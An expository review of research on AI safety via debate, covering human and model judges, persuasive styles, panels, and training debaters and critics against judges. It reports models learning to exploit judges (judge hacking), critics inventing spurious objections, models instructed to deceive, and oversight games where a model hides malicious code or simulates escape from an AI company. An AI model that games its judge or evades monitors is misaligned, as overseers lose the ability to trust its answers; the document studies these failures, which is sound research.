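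Judges' confidence after the debate was more informative than in the COVID-19 experiment. When judges were at least 85 per cent confident, 75 per cent of their judgements were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all judgements. But they were that confident in only about a quarter of judgements.

Reading debates did little to improve the accuracy of the eight models that served as judges. Without any special instructions, most of the commercial models already answered correctly 85 to 93 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this may be chance. Reading debates lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about the level of guessing.

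The researchers also told the judges to hold a true or a false belief about each subject. GPT-4o then gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was given a false belief, it was right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't necessarily show that good reasons couldn't change its mind. The researchers told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. A model that kept its belief may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

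### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by combining human verdicts from the same experiment into group votes. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debates and 62.5 per cent after them. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains are significant and are the largest in the study, but they measure the effect of the debates rather than the effect of voting. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61 per cent of the time after a debate, so majority voting added only about 1 point and weighting by confidence about 4.

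Discussing a debate with other people did not improve participants' accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but this could be due to chance.

Discussion could even make judges less accurate when they were all models of the same kind. The researchers set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies a true belief and the rest a false one. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell significantly, from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for judges in the majority. When consensus was not required, the figures were 25 and 8 per cent. Agreement reached because a judge is outnumbered lacks the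 authority that Habermas gives to agreement based on reasons.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed several models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, whereas the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. The researchers had also given the judges on the mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds helped. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

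The paper suggests that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones when the judges are all alike, because minority judges who had the right answer gave it up more often than those who had the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of three, however, this difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for the judges' confidence (*p* = 0.22). The evidence that judges followed the majority is much stronger than the evidence that they preferred false positions.

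### Verdicts that follow the style

A judge can also go wrong because one side presents its case more effectively. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had two models debate who was guilty in a detective story. One accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had read the story, and the rules let them interpret its facts but not invent any. The researchers then rewrote only one side's speeches, using one of four styles that exploit known weaknesses in human judgement, such as a tendency to mistake length or technical language for substance. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by naming the culprit.

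On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, a side using such a style would win about 59 per cent of the time. The researchers gave the styles to the false side as often as to the true one, so the shift was due to presentation rather than evidence.

The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which style a judge should watch for. The styles also differed in more than wording, because the longer speeches contained an additional reason, which a judge could properly give some weight.

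Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their influence. They showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict in favour of the rewritten side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Speeches in the same styles would probably have moved people less without this selection. But the selected debates may be the relevant ones for AI safety, because training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways the judge.

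Judges named the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the debater who accused him spoke first, and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. The two figures average about half, so these debates did little to help people find the culprit. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers found most suspicious.

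People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it better. The 88 participants who correctly said which side was biased had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a debater's case may be quicker to call the debater biased. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help.

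### Why rated quality is not validity

Scoring the quality of arguments separately might keep judges from being swayed by a debater's overall performance, but a result in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) should make people wary of this. The researchers asked four language models 145 moral and other contested questions, and counted an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently, even when they reworded the question. The models then debated both for and against their beliefs, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

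All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments that the same debater had made on opposite sides of a question. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they tended to offer more evidence.

Debaters were more successful when they defended their own beliefs. The paper takes this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but a simpler explanation is that the judge often shared those beliefs. On any given question, the judge chose the same answer about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were debating, so it probably had its own beliefs. Language models learn from similar text and may share many beliefs. The judge also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns, whereas people in the detective experiment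 tended to side with the first speaker.

The quality ratings don't measure validity. They favour arguments against the models' own beliefs, so if those beliefs are right more often than not, the ratings will usually favour the wrong side. If the beliefs are no better than guesses, the ratings depend on something unrelated to which side is right. This matters most on questions without ground truth, where it is tempting to treat the side with the higher-rated arguments as the better supported one.

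A rater can see whether an argument is clear and gives examples but, as Habermas held, can't judge its strength from the argument alone. One model did all the rating in this experiment. Human raters might have disagreed with it, but they too would need to know what an argument had left out to judge its strength.

### When a critic helps

Objections can help a judge if they point to something the judge can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison without a critic,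 the proposer defended its own solution. This comparison is a fairer test of debate than ordinary consultancy, because the researchers never told a model to defend an answer it would not have given.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. For each kind of solution, *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and *R* is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 per cent of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent, because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

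The last two columns of the table show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked without a critic | Judge checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
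| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge would work through that input. In these pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own, citing the critic's opinion as evidence instead of following up the objection.

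The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings, as Elasky and colleagues point out. Since both conditions held in three of them and both failed in the other two, the experiment can't show whether one condition alone would be enough. The size of the benefit also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing in the table fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

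The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Where the critic helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases as judges who also saw the rebuttals. The judge could often settle the dispute at once because the critic had already named the input or grid square that the solution got wrong, whereas in the theory of debate, the later rounds narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it.

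### Where debate has raised accuracy

The judges who gained from debate lacked information that the debaters could supply, such as a sentence from a hidden story, facts about an unfamiliar technology or an input that breaks a program. Judges who already knew the answer had little to gain and sometimes did worse. This may explain why people benefited in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues but most models did not, though people and models differ in many other ways.

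The largest gains came when the judge could also check what the debaters supplied. People's accuracy was 28 points higher with verified quotations than when they answered alone. People who read debates about unfamiliar technologies but could not check them gained between 4 and 16 points. The questions and the debaters also differed between these experiments, so checking may explain only part of the difference. Judges also have to use the chance to check, and in two of Elasky and colleagues' pairings they mostly did not.

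Even where accuracy rises, many individual verdicts may still depend on who spoke more impressively. If experimenters give each speaking style to the true side as often as to the false one, the effects of style largely cancel out in the average score. But style can still affect the verdict in a single debate, such as one a city holds about a bridge.

A debate is most likely to help the official in charge of that bridge when one copy of the model can point her to figures in the file. When she can't check a claim, such as the one about cracks, she is in much the same position as the people who read debates about unfamiliar technologies, who were still wrong about four times in ten after reading them.

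## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Debate was first proposed as a way to train AI systems, but most of the debaters in those experiments were ordinary chatbots, which argue before a judge much as they would before anyone else. A trained debater has argued before the same judge many thousands of times, and its training has reinforced whatever worked.

Suppose the official in charge of the cracked bridge believes reports a little too readily when they cite a building standard by number. An ordinary chatbot cites one only now and then, so her weakness does little harm. But if the city trains the chatbot on her verdicts, reports that cite a standard will win slightly more often, and training will reinforce the habit until every report cites one, relevant or not. This can happen without anyone intending it. Training also reinforces valid arguments, but only as far as they convince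 her.

### Reward without accuracy

Reward hacking means learning to exploit systematic errors in whatever supplies the reward, so that the reward rises but the work does not improve. In judge hacking, the reward comes from a judge's verdicts, and the model wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Researchers can detect this only on questions whose answers they know, by tracking how often the judge approves and how often the model is right during training. Both rates may rise at first, since solving a problem is one way to convince a judge. If approval keeps rising while accuracy falls, the model has found an easier way to convince the judge than solving the problem.

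The early evidence was mixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a model on people's approval can reward convincing answers that contain factual errors. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves. The experiment assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so it could not show whether self-play teaches a model to choose correct answers.

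In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far a judge's approval can diverge from accuracy when no opponent objects. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The required reply format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval did not become inflated.

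The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is usually right has fewer chances to mislead. When Qwen3-4B could reason at length and was right 84 per cent of the time, the gap was only about 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on questions that are hard for the model, where people also most need help with supervision.

Adding judges did not solve the problem. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that juries could reduce judge hacking, but the debaters in their experiment had not been trained to fool the panels. Zhou built a panel of three models from different developers that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel played no part in Qwen3-4B's training, yet it accepted 44 per cent of the wrong answers before that training and 55 per cent afterwards. When Zhou trained the model against the panel, the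 figure rose from 41 to 73 per cent. Judges from different developers evidently share some weaknesses, and a model that has to convince all of them learns to exploit those.

Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's did help. Zhou's judge accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers when told to recompute the result and reject when in doubt, but only 1 per cent when it had to commit to an answer first. But this judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems by itself. In a test on programming problems, the smallest judge usually committed to a wrong answer, and committing first made its approval slightly less reliable. Debate is meant for judges who can't work out an answer of their own, like the official who can't calculate the strength of a pier.

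### Does a better judge help?

A more discerning judge should be harder to exploit, but this may depend on the capability of the model trying to convince it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on the same kind of mathematics problems against various judges, in 12 pairings. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, although the judges' approval rose wherever Wang recorded it. When he rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5 points, so the judges were at least part of the reason it had improved so little. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either reward.

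Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end (rank correlation −0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone was a poor predictor of how much a judge would be fooled. Three judges of about the same size, from different developers, lost 37, 67 and 85 per cent of their initial tendency to reject wrong answers from the smaller model. Even the best judge in the study came to accept about half of the wrong answers.

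Wang also asked whether a judge takes longer to be fooled if it is further ahead of the model it supervises. In both of the comparisons he had chosen in advance to test this, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, whereas debate is meant for weaker judges. Claude Opus 5.5 did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang says he checked the results.

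### A critic during training

In these two studies, the judge heard only one side. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent would have protected it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

The Google DeepMind team trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both a generator, which wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a critic, which read each solution and argued that it was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the generator's final answer was correct. The researchers did not train the judge further. They asked it for eight verdicts on each solution and split the reward in proportion. If six verdicts favoured the generator, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

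The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems by itself. The generator began slightly below that level but soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it. The researchers knew the correct answers but, in the main experiment, used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the generator without a critic, rewarding whatever convinced the judge. They also trained it on verifiable rewards, using a program to check each final answer against the known one. This gave an approximate ceiling for what a judge could achieve.

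| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Holds steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Holds steady |

Replacing the judge with known answers raised peak accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Adding a critic raised it by 2.1 points, or 45 per cent of that gain. The percentage is uncertain because the researchers trained only one model on known answers. If that model's peak had been a point lower, the figure would have been 57 per cent, and if it had been a point higher, 37 per cent.

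Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not fall after the peak. If it did fall, developers would need to stop training when the decline began, which they can't detect without known answers.

It held because the judge continued to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

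MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong ones it approves and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.58. If it later approves 74 correct solutions and 23 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.17, while the generator's reward rises from 80 to 97 per cent without any improvement in the mathematics. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 85 to 76 per cent, which might not cause alarm.

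The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer with one. Slower learning in debate may explain part of this difference. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers made each training update a quarter as large in debate, and only half of the training examples improved the generator's solutions.

Debate also helped when the researchers handicapped the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The handicapped judge was easier to hack, but letting the generator rebut the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the ordinary judge's level with a critique alone. A rebuttal made no difference for the ordinary judge. This is encouraging for weak judges, but it doesn't show how well debate would work with a much larger capability gap.

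### Right answers and sound reasoning

The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, so a generator that reached the right number by a faulty argument was supposed to win. It also counts as a success in the accuracy figures. Developers who reward models for matching known answers likewise reward faulty arguments that reach those answers.

Scoring the final answer also makes the judge's job harder. In theory, the critic can win a debate by pointing to one bad step, which the judge then checks. But a solution with a bad step may still end in the right answer, so the judge in this experiment might have had to solve the whole problem even after confirming the critic's objection. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

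In a separate experiment, they tested whether a critic could get the judge to accept the truth. They stopped training the generator and trained the critic with the help of the known answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the true verdict, whether for or against the solution. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first opinion too rarely.

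Skill at convincing a judge also transfers to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generator trained on known answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on practised ones. The gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. They suggest that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few training questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on every question.

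### How the critic won without a word limit

The good results came only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early experiments, its critiques grew steadily longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Human judges may share this weakness. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that accuracy would then collapse. The team solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic could still reason privately without a length limit.

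Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players. This conclusion deserves as much weight as the 45 per cent. Adding an opponent gave the judge a second source of arguments, but also a second model with an incentive to exploit the judge. With the limit in place, the critic often pointed to real gaps in a solution, but it still raised trivial complaints and relied on emphatic language. It often conceded early in training that a solution was correct, but rarely did so by the end.

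The team also tried to prevent judge hacking without a critic. They first had the judge compare two solutions to the same problem instead of assessing one, in the hope that the comparison would make a wrong solution easier to spot. The generator hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one. They also required the generator to write its solution in short numbered steps, but this lowered peak accuracy and did not prevent a decline. The result with a critic is more impressive because making solutions easier to inspect was not enough.

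### Better answers from a misled judge

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this exploitation grew worse during training.

Wells and colleagues trained on easier problems than Kenton and colleagues did, and their model could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells's team to weaken the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. Kenton's team used a more capable model, but the problems were hard enough that the model could still improve at both solving and criticising. This could explain why the results differed, because a critic whose opponent is nearly always right has few real errors to find and can often win only by inventing one. But the limits on reasoning length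 may also matter, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

A generator can improve even while the critic is misleading its judge, because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score best. If spurious objections lower the scores of correct and wrong solutions by similar amounts, the correct ones still score higher. A critic that always objects also tends to cause a less damaging kind of mistake, the rejection of correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues point out that rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward, whereas approving a wrong one teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

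Elasky and colleagues made this point in their study of debate as a source of reward labels, which are verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" that developers can use as rewards in training. Where a critic helped, the labels contained fewer errors of the more harmful kind. Before developers rely on such labels, they suggest checking that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and reported that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability.

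But they did not train any models on the labels, so their results describe a judge facing debaters that had not yet learned the judge's weaknesses. A judge who passes both checks at the start of training may fail them later, and developers would have to repeat the checks as training goes on.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment examined this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated how accurate the submitted solutions would be if the model could draw several and submit the one most likely to win. On programming problems, submitting the solution the judge rated highest reduced accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Letting the critic also choose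 its most damaging critiques made no measurable difference.

In preliminary experiments, however, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a critic that did not train alongside the generator. The two results may be compatible. An untrained critic may be good enough for choosing among existing solutions, since these can't contain a trick that the model has never used. Training can produce new tricks, which the critic may have to learn to expose. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

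### What the debate is for

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a dishonest critic because they would use debate only to train the generator. After training, they would keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Even if the critic lies, they regard the protocol as working correctly so long as the generator learns to give correct answers. They still see the critic's judge hacking as a serious drawback, because limiting the critic to prevent it may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

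If the official decides after listening to a debate about the bridge, her own verdict has to track validity. If she instead consults a model trained through debate, she hears no debate, and the earlier verdicts matter only for their effect on the model's training. Individual verdicts can then be wrong, as long as correct answers are rewarded more on average. But she can no longer weigh the objections herself, so she depends entirely on the training having worked.

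Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to give most of the verdicts, because attempts at a long task can be millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, far too many for people to read quickly. People would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

### A rule instead of good will

The Google DeepMind team first tried to make the critic fair by telling it to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and raised only flaws that affected the answer. They told another critic to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, the two behaved the same way, because both received more reward when the generator lost.

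The reward could also override bad instructions. A generator told to give wrong answers did so at first, but training brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because giving correct answers was the easier way to win. Training had less effect on a critic told to mislead the handicapped judge. It kept inventing errors and was rewarded for them because the judge believed them.

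A limit on how much the critic could say kept the contest informative. It served a purpose related to Habermas's condition of an equal voice by preventing one side from winning through sheer volume. Habermas also expected participants to be sincere, which this critic was not. In this case, a procedural rule partly achieved what he expected good will to achieve.

The word limit applies to critiques and rebuttals but not to the original solution, so the two sides do not get equal time. This makes up for the critic's advantage of speaking second. The critic can adapt its attack to the solution, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out, while the generator has to write something that will withstand an attack it hasn't seen. Equal time would therefore not give them an equal chance. The limit also keeps a speaker from overwhelming the judge, whereas Habermas's condition keeps others from silencing a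 speaker.

Some sound objections need more than 150 words, and the word limit would exclude them. On Habermas's account, suppressing relevant arguments is a reason to distrust the outcome. In mathematics, researchers can test different limits against known answers to see whether accuracy suffers. The city has no known answer for its bridge, so it could not easily tell whether a limit had stopped a bad critic from winning or kept a good one from explaining why the pier will fail.

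## How much is a verdict worth when the debaters far outmatch the judge?

The official in charge of the bridge has no known answer to check her verdict against. She knows only that one side convinced her. How much her verdict is worth depends on how often that side would have convinced her if it had been wrong.

Suppose a speaker convinces the official 60 per cent of the time when it is right and 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong, and before listening she thinks it equally likely to be either. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, being convinced multiplies her odds by 60/20, from 1:1 to 3:1, so she should be 75 per cent sure that the speaker is right. A far more skilful speaker convinces her 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 85 per cent when it is wrong. Being convinced now multiplies her odds by only 95/85, or about 1.12, so she should be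 about 53 per cent sure. The second speaker convinces her more often when it is right, but her conviction is almost no evidence that it is right, because she would probably have been convinced either way.

The official learns more when the skilful speaker fails to convince her. It fails 5 per cent of the time when it is right and 15 per cent when it is wrong, so an unconvinced official should put its chance of being right at 25 per cent. But this happens in one conversation in ten. If she believes the speaker whenever it convinces her and disbelieves it otherwise, she will be right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent with the clumsier speaker.

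The judge can't work out these rates from how convinced she feels, so somebody has to measure them on questions with known answers. The consultant in the COVID-19 experiment changed opposing judges' minds 75 and 51 per cent of the time, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 60 per cent. In the conspiracy theory experiments, chatbots that were free to lie moved beliefs about equally far in both directions, so a change of belief was almost no evidence.

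### Skill cancels, but bias does not

Debate is supposed to solve this problem by giving the skilful speaker an equally skilful opponent. A simple model shows how far that can work. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for an even chance and positive for anything better. Suppose that three advantages add up on this scale:

log-odds that the true side wins = *R* + *S* + *B*

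*R* is the true side's advantage in reasons, as far as the judge can appreciate them. *S* is the skill of the true side's debater minus the opponent's. *B* is the judge's bias toward the true answer, which is negative if she leans toward the false one. The values below are again invented.

| Case | *R* | *S* | *B* | True side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, no bias | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
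| More skilful liar, no bias | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 27% |
| Equal skill, bias against the truth | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 38% |
| Equal skill, bias toward the truth | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 92% |

In the first row, only the difference in the debaters' skill matters, not whether both are mediocre or both are superhuman. This is the best argument for debate over a single adviser. But an opponent doesn't cancel the judge's bias, and a bias of −1.5 turns a likely win for the true side into a likely loss.

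The gap between debaters and judge can also matter in this model when the debaters are equally skilled. If the reasons become too difficult for the judge, she sees little difference between them. With *R* at 0.2 and no bias, the true side wins only 55 per cent of the time. Bias may grow as well, since debaters trained against a judge learn her biases. Both sides can exploit a general weakness, such as a taste for long speeches, so its effects may cancel out, but a belief that old bridges are sturdier than they look helps only the side arguing "safe".

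Average scores can hide such a bias. If it favours the true answer on half the questions and the false one on the other half, the judge's average score is 65 per cent, the mean of the last two rows of the table. This is slightly below the unbiased judge's score, but on half the questions she does worse than a coin toss. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling judges with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from which answer they tend to give. This ability and this tendency correspond roughly to *R* and *B* in the model above.

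A more capable judge is less biased, but still biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested language models as judges of pairs of answers. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32 per cent of cases, and the stronger MiniMax models did so in 12 to 15 per cent. A measure of how readily harmless padding swayed the judge fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. None of these judges faced a debater trained to exploit their remaining biases.

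### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how a weaker model's chance of supervising a stronger one depends on the gap between them. They treated supervision as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. From the results of many pairings, they gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

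*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*ᵍ)/400))

where *E*ₕ is Houdini's rating and *E*ᵍ the Guard's. This has the same form as the model above, with a lead of 400 points equal to about 2.3 on the log-odds scale. They then plotted each rating against the model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model, the Guard, acted as judge and had to pick the correct one. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because the set-up is adversarial, and it would also be expected if the skills of equally matched debaters cancel out. The pattern held on three of the four sets of questions, while on the fourth, the performance of both judges and debaters mostly stayed flat as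 capability rose. The results were less reassuring in a different game, in which a model called Houdini hid a malicious function in a computer program. Houdini's rating rose faster with capability than the Guard's did, though mainly because more capable models more often produced a hidden function that worked.

Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how well a chain of supervisors would do. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 500 points more capable than the first Guard, its rating as Houdini is 300 points above that Guard's rating, and both ratings rise one for one with general ability. Their formula then gives a 15 per cent chance of success with one step, 18 per cent with two and 16 per cent with three. Beyond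 two steps, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each step shorter.

For a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia (a party game about spotting a secret killer), 10.0 per cent for the hidden code and 9.4 per cent for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player of the other games almost never wins. Debate was therefore only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. As the gap grows, its success rate levels off at about 50 per cent, so the judge's verdict becomes no more reliable than a guess.

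These percentages are much less certain than they look. The strongest model in the study scored 1377 on Chatbot Arena and the weakest 1103, a difference of only 274 points, so the estimate for a 400-point gap extends straight lines beyond the data. In Engels and colleagues' theory, such lines can level off, as they do in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw even if one is cleverer. Persuasion may also have a ceiling, but the estimates assume it isn't reached.

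Other assumptions could make the estimates too optimistic. The researchers told models to deceive instead of training them to do it. They assumed that the steps in the chain fail independently, although one overlooked weakness could affect all of them. They also set aside the possibility that the two debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, or that one answer might be easier to argue for whether or not it is true, which is the bias *B*. With only 20 questions from each source, the experiment could hardly have measured that bias. The result supports the claim that a wide gap is dangerous even with equally skilled debaters, but a city can't use it to decide how wide a gap is acceptable.

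### Juries whose members make different mistakes

A systematic error does more damage in debate than its frequency suggests. A judge who thinks 91 is prime may be right about the other 99 numbers up to 100, but a liar can steer every debate about how many of them are prime to 91. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a debate protocol as a tree of questions with human answers at the ends of the branches. A liar can win if even one of those answers is wrong.

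Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If one juror thinks 91 is prime but the others know it isn't, a dishonest debater can no longer win by steering the dispute to that claim. Voudouris and colleagues insist on assessing a jury by its performance on the claims a liar can reach, since a jury with a good average may still be unanimously wrong about one of them.

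The case for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 how majority voting affects accuracy when jurors err independently. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority vote of 11 jurors is right about 75 per cent of the time, and that of 101 jurors about 98 per cent. But if each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority vote of 101 jurors is right about 2 per cent of the time. A jury is therefore less accurate than a single juror on any question where the debaters have found a bias that misleads most of its members.

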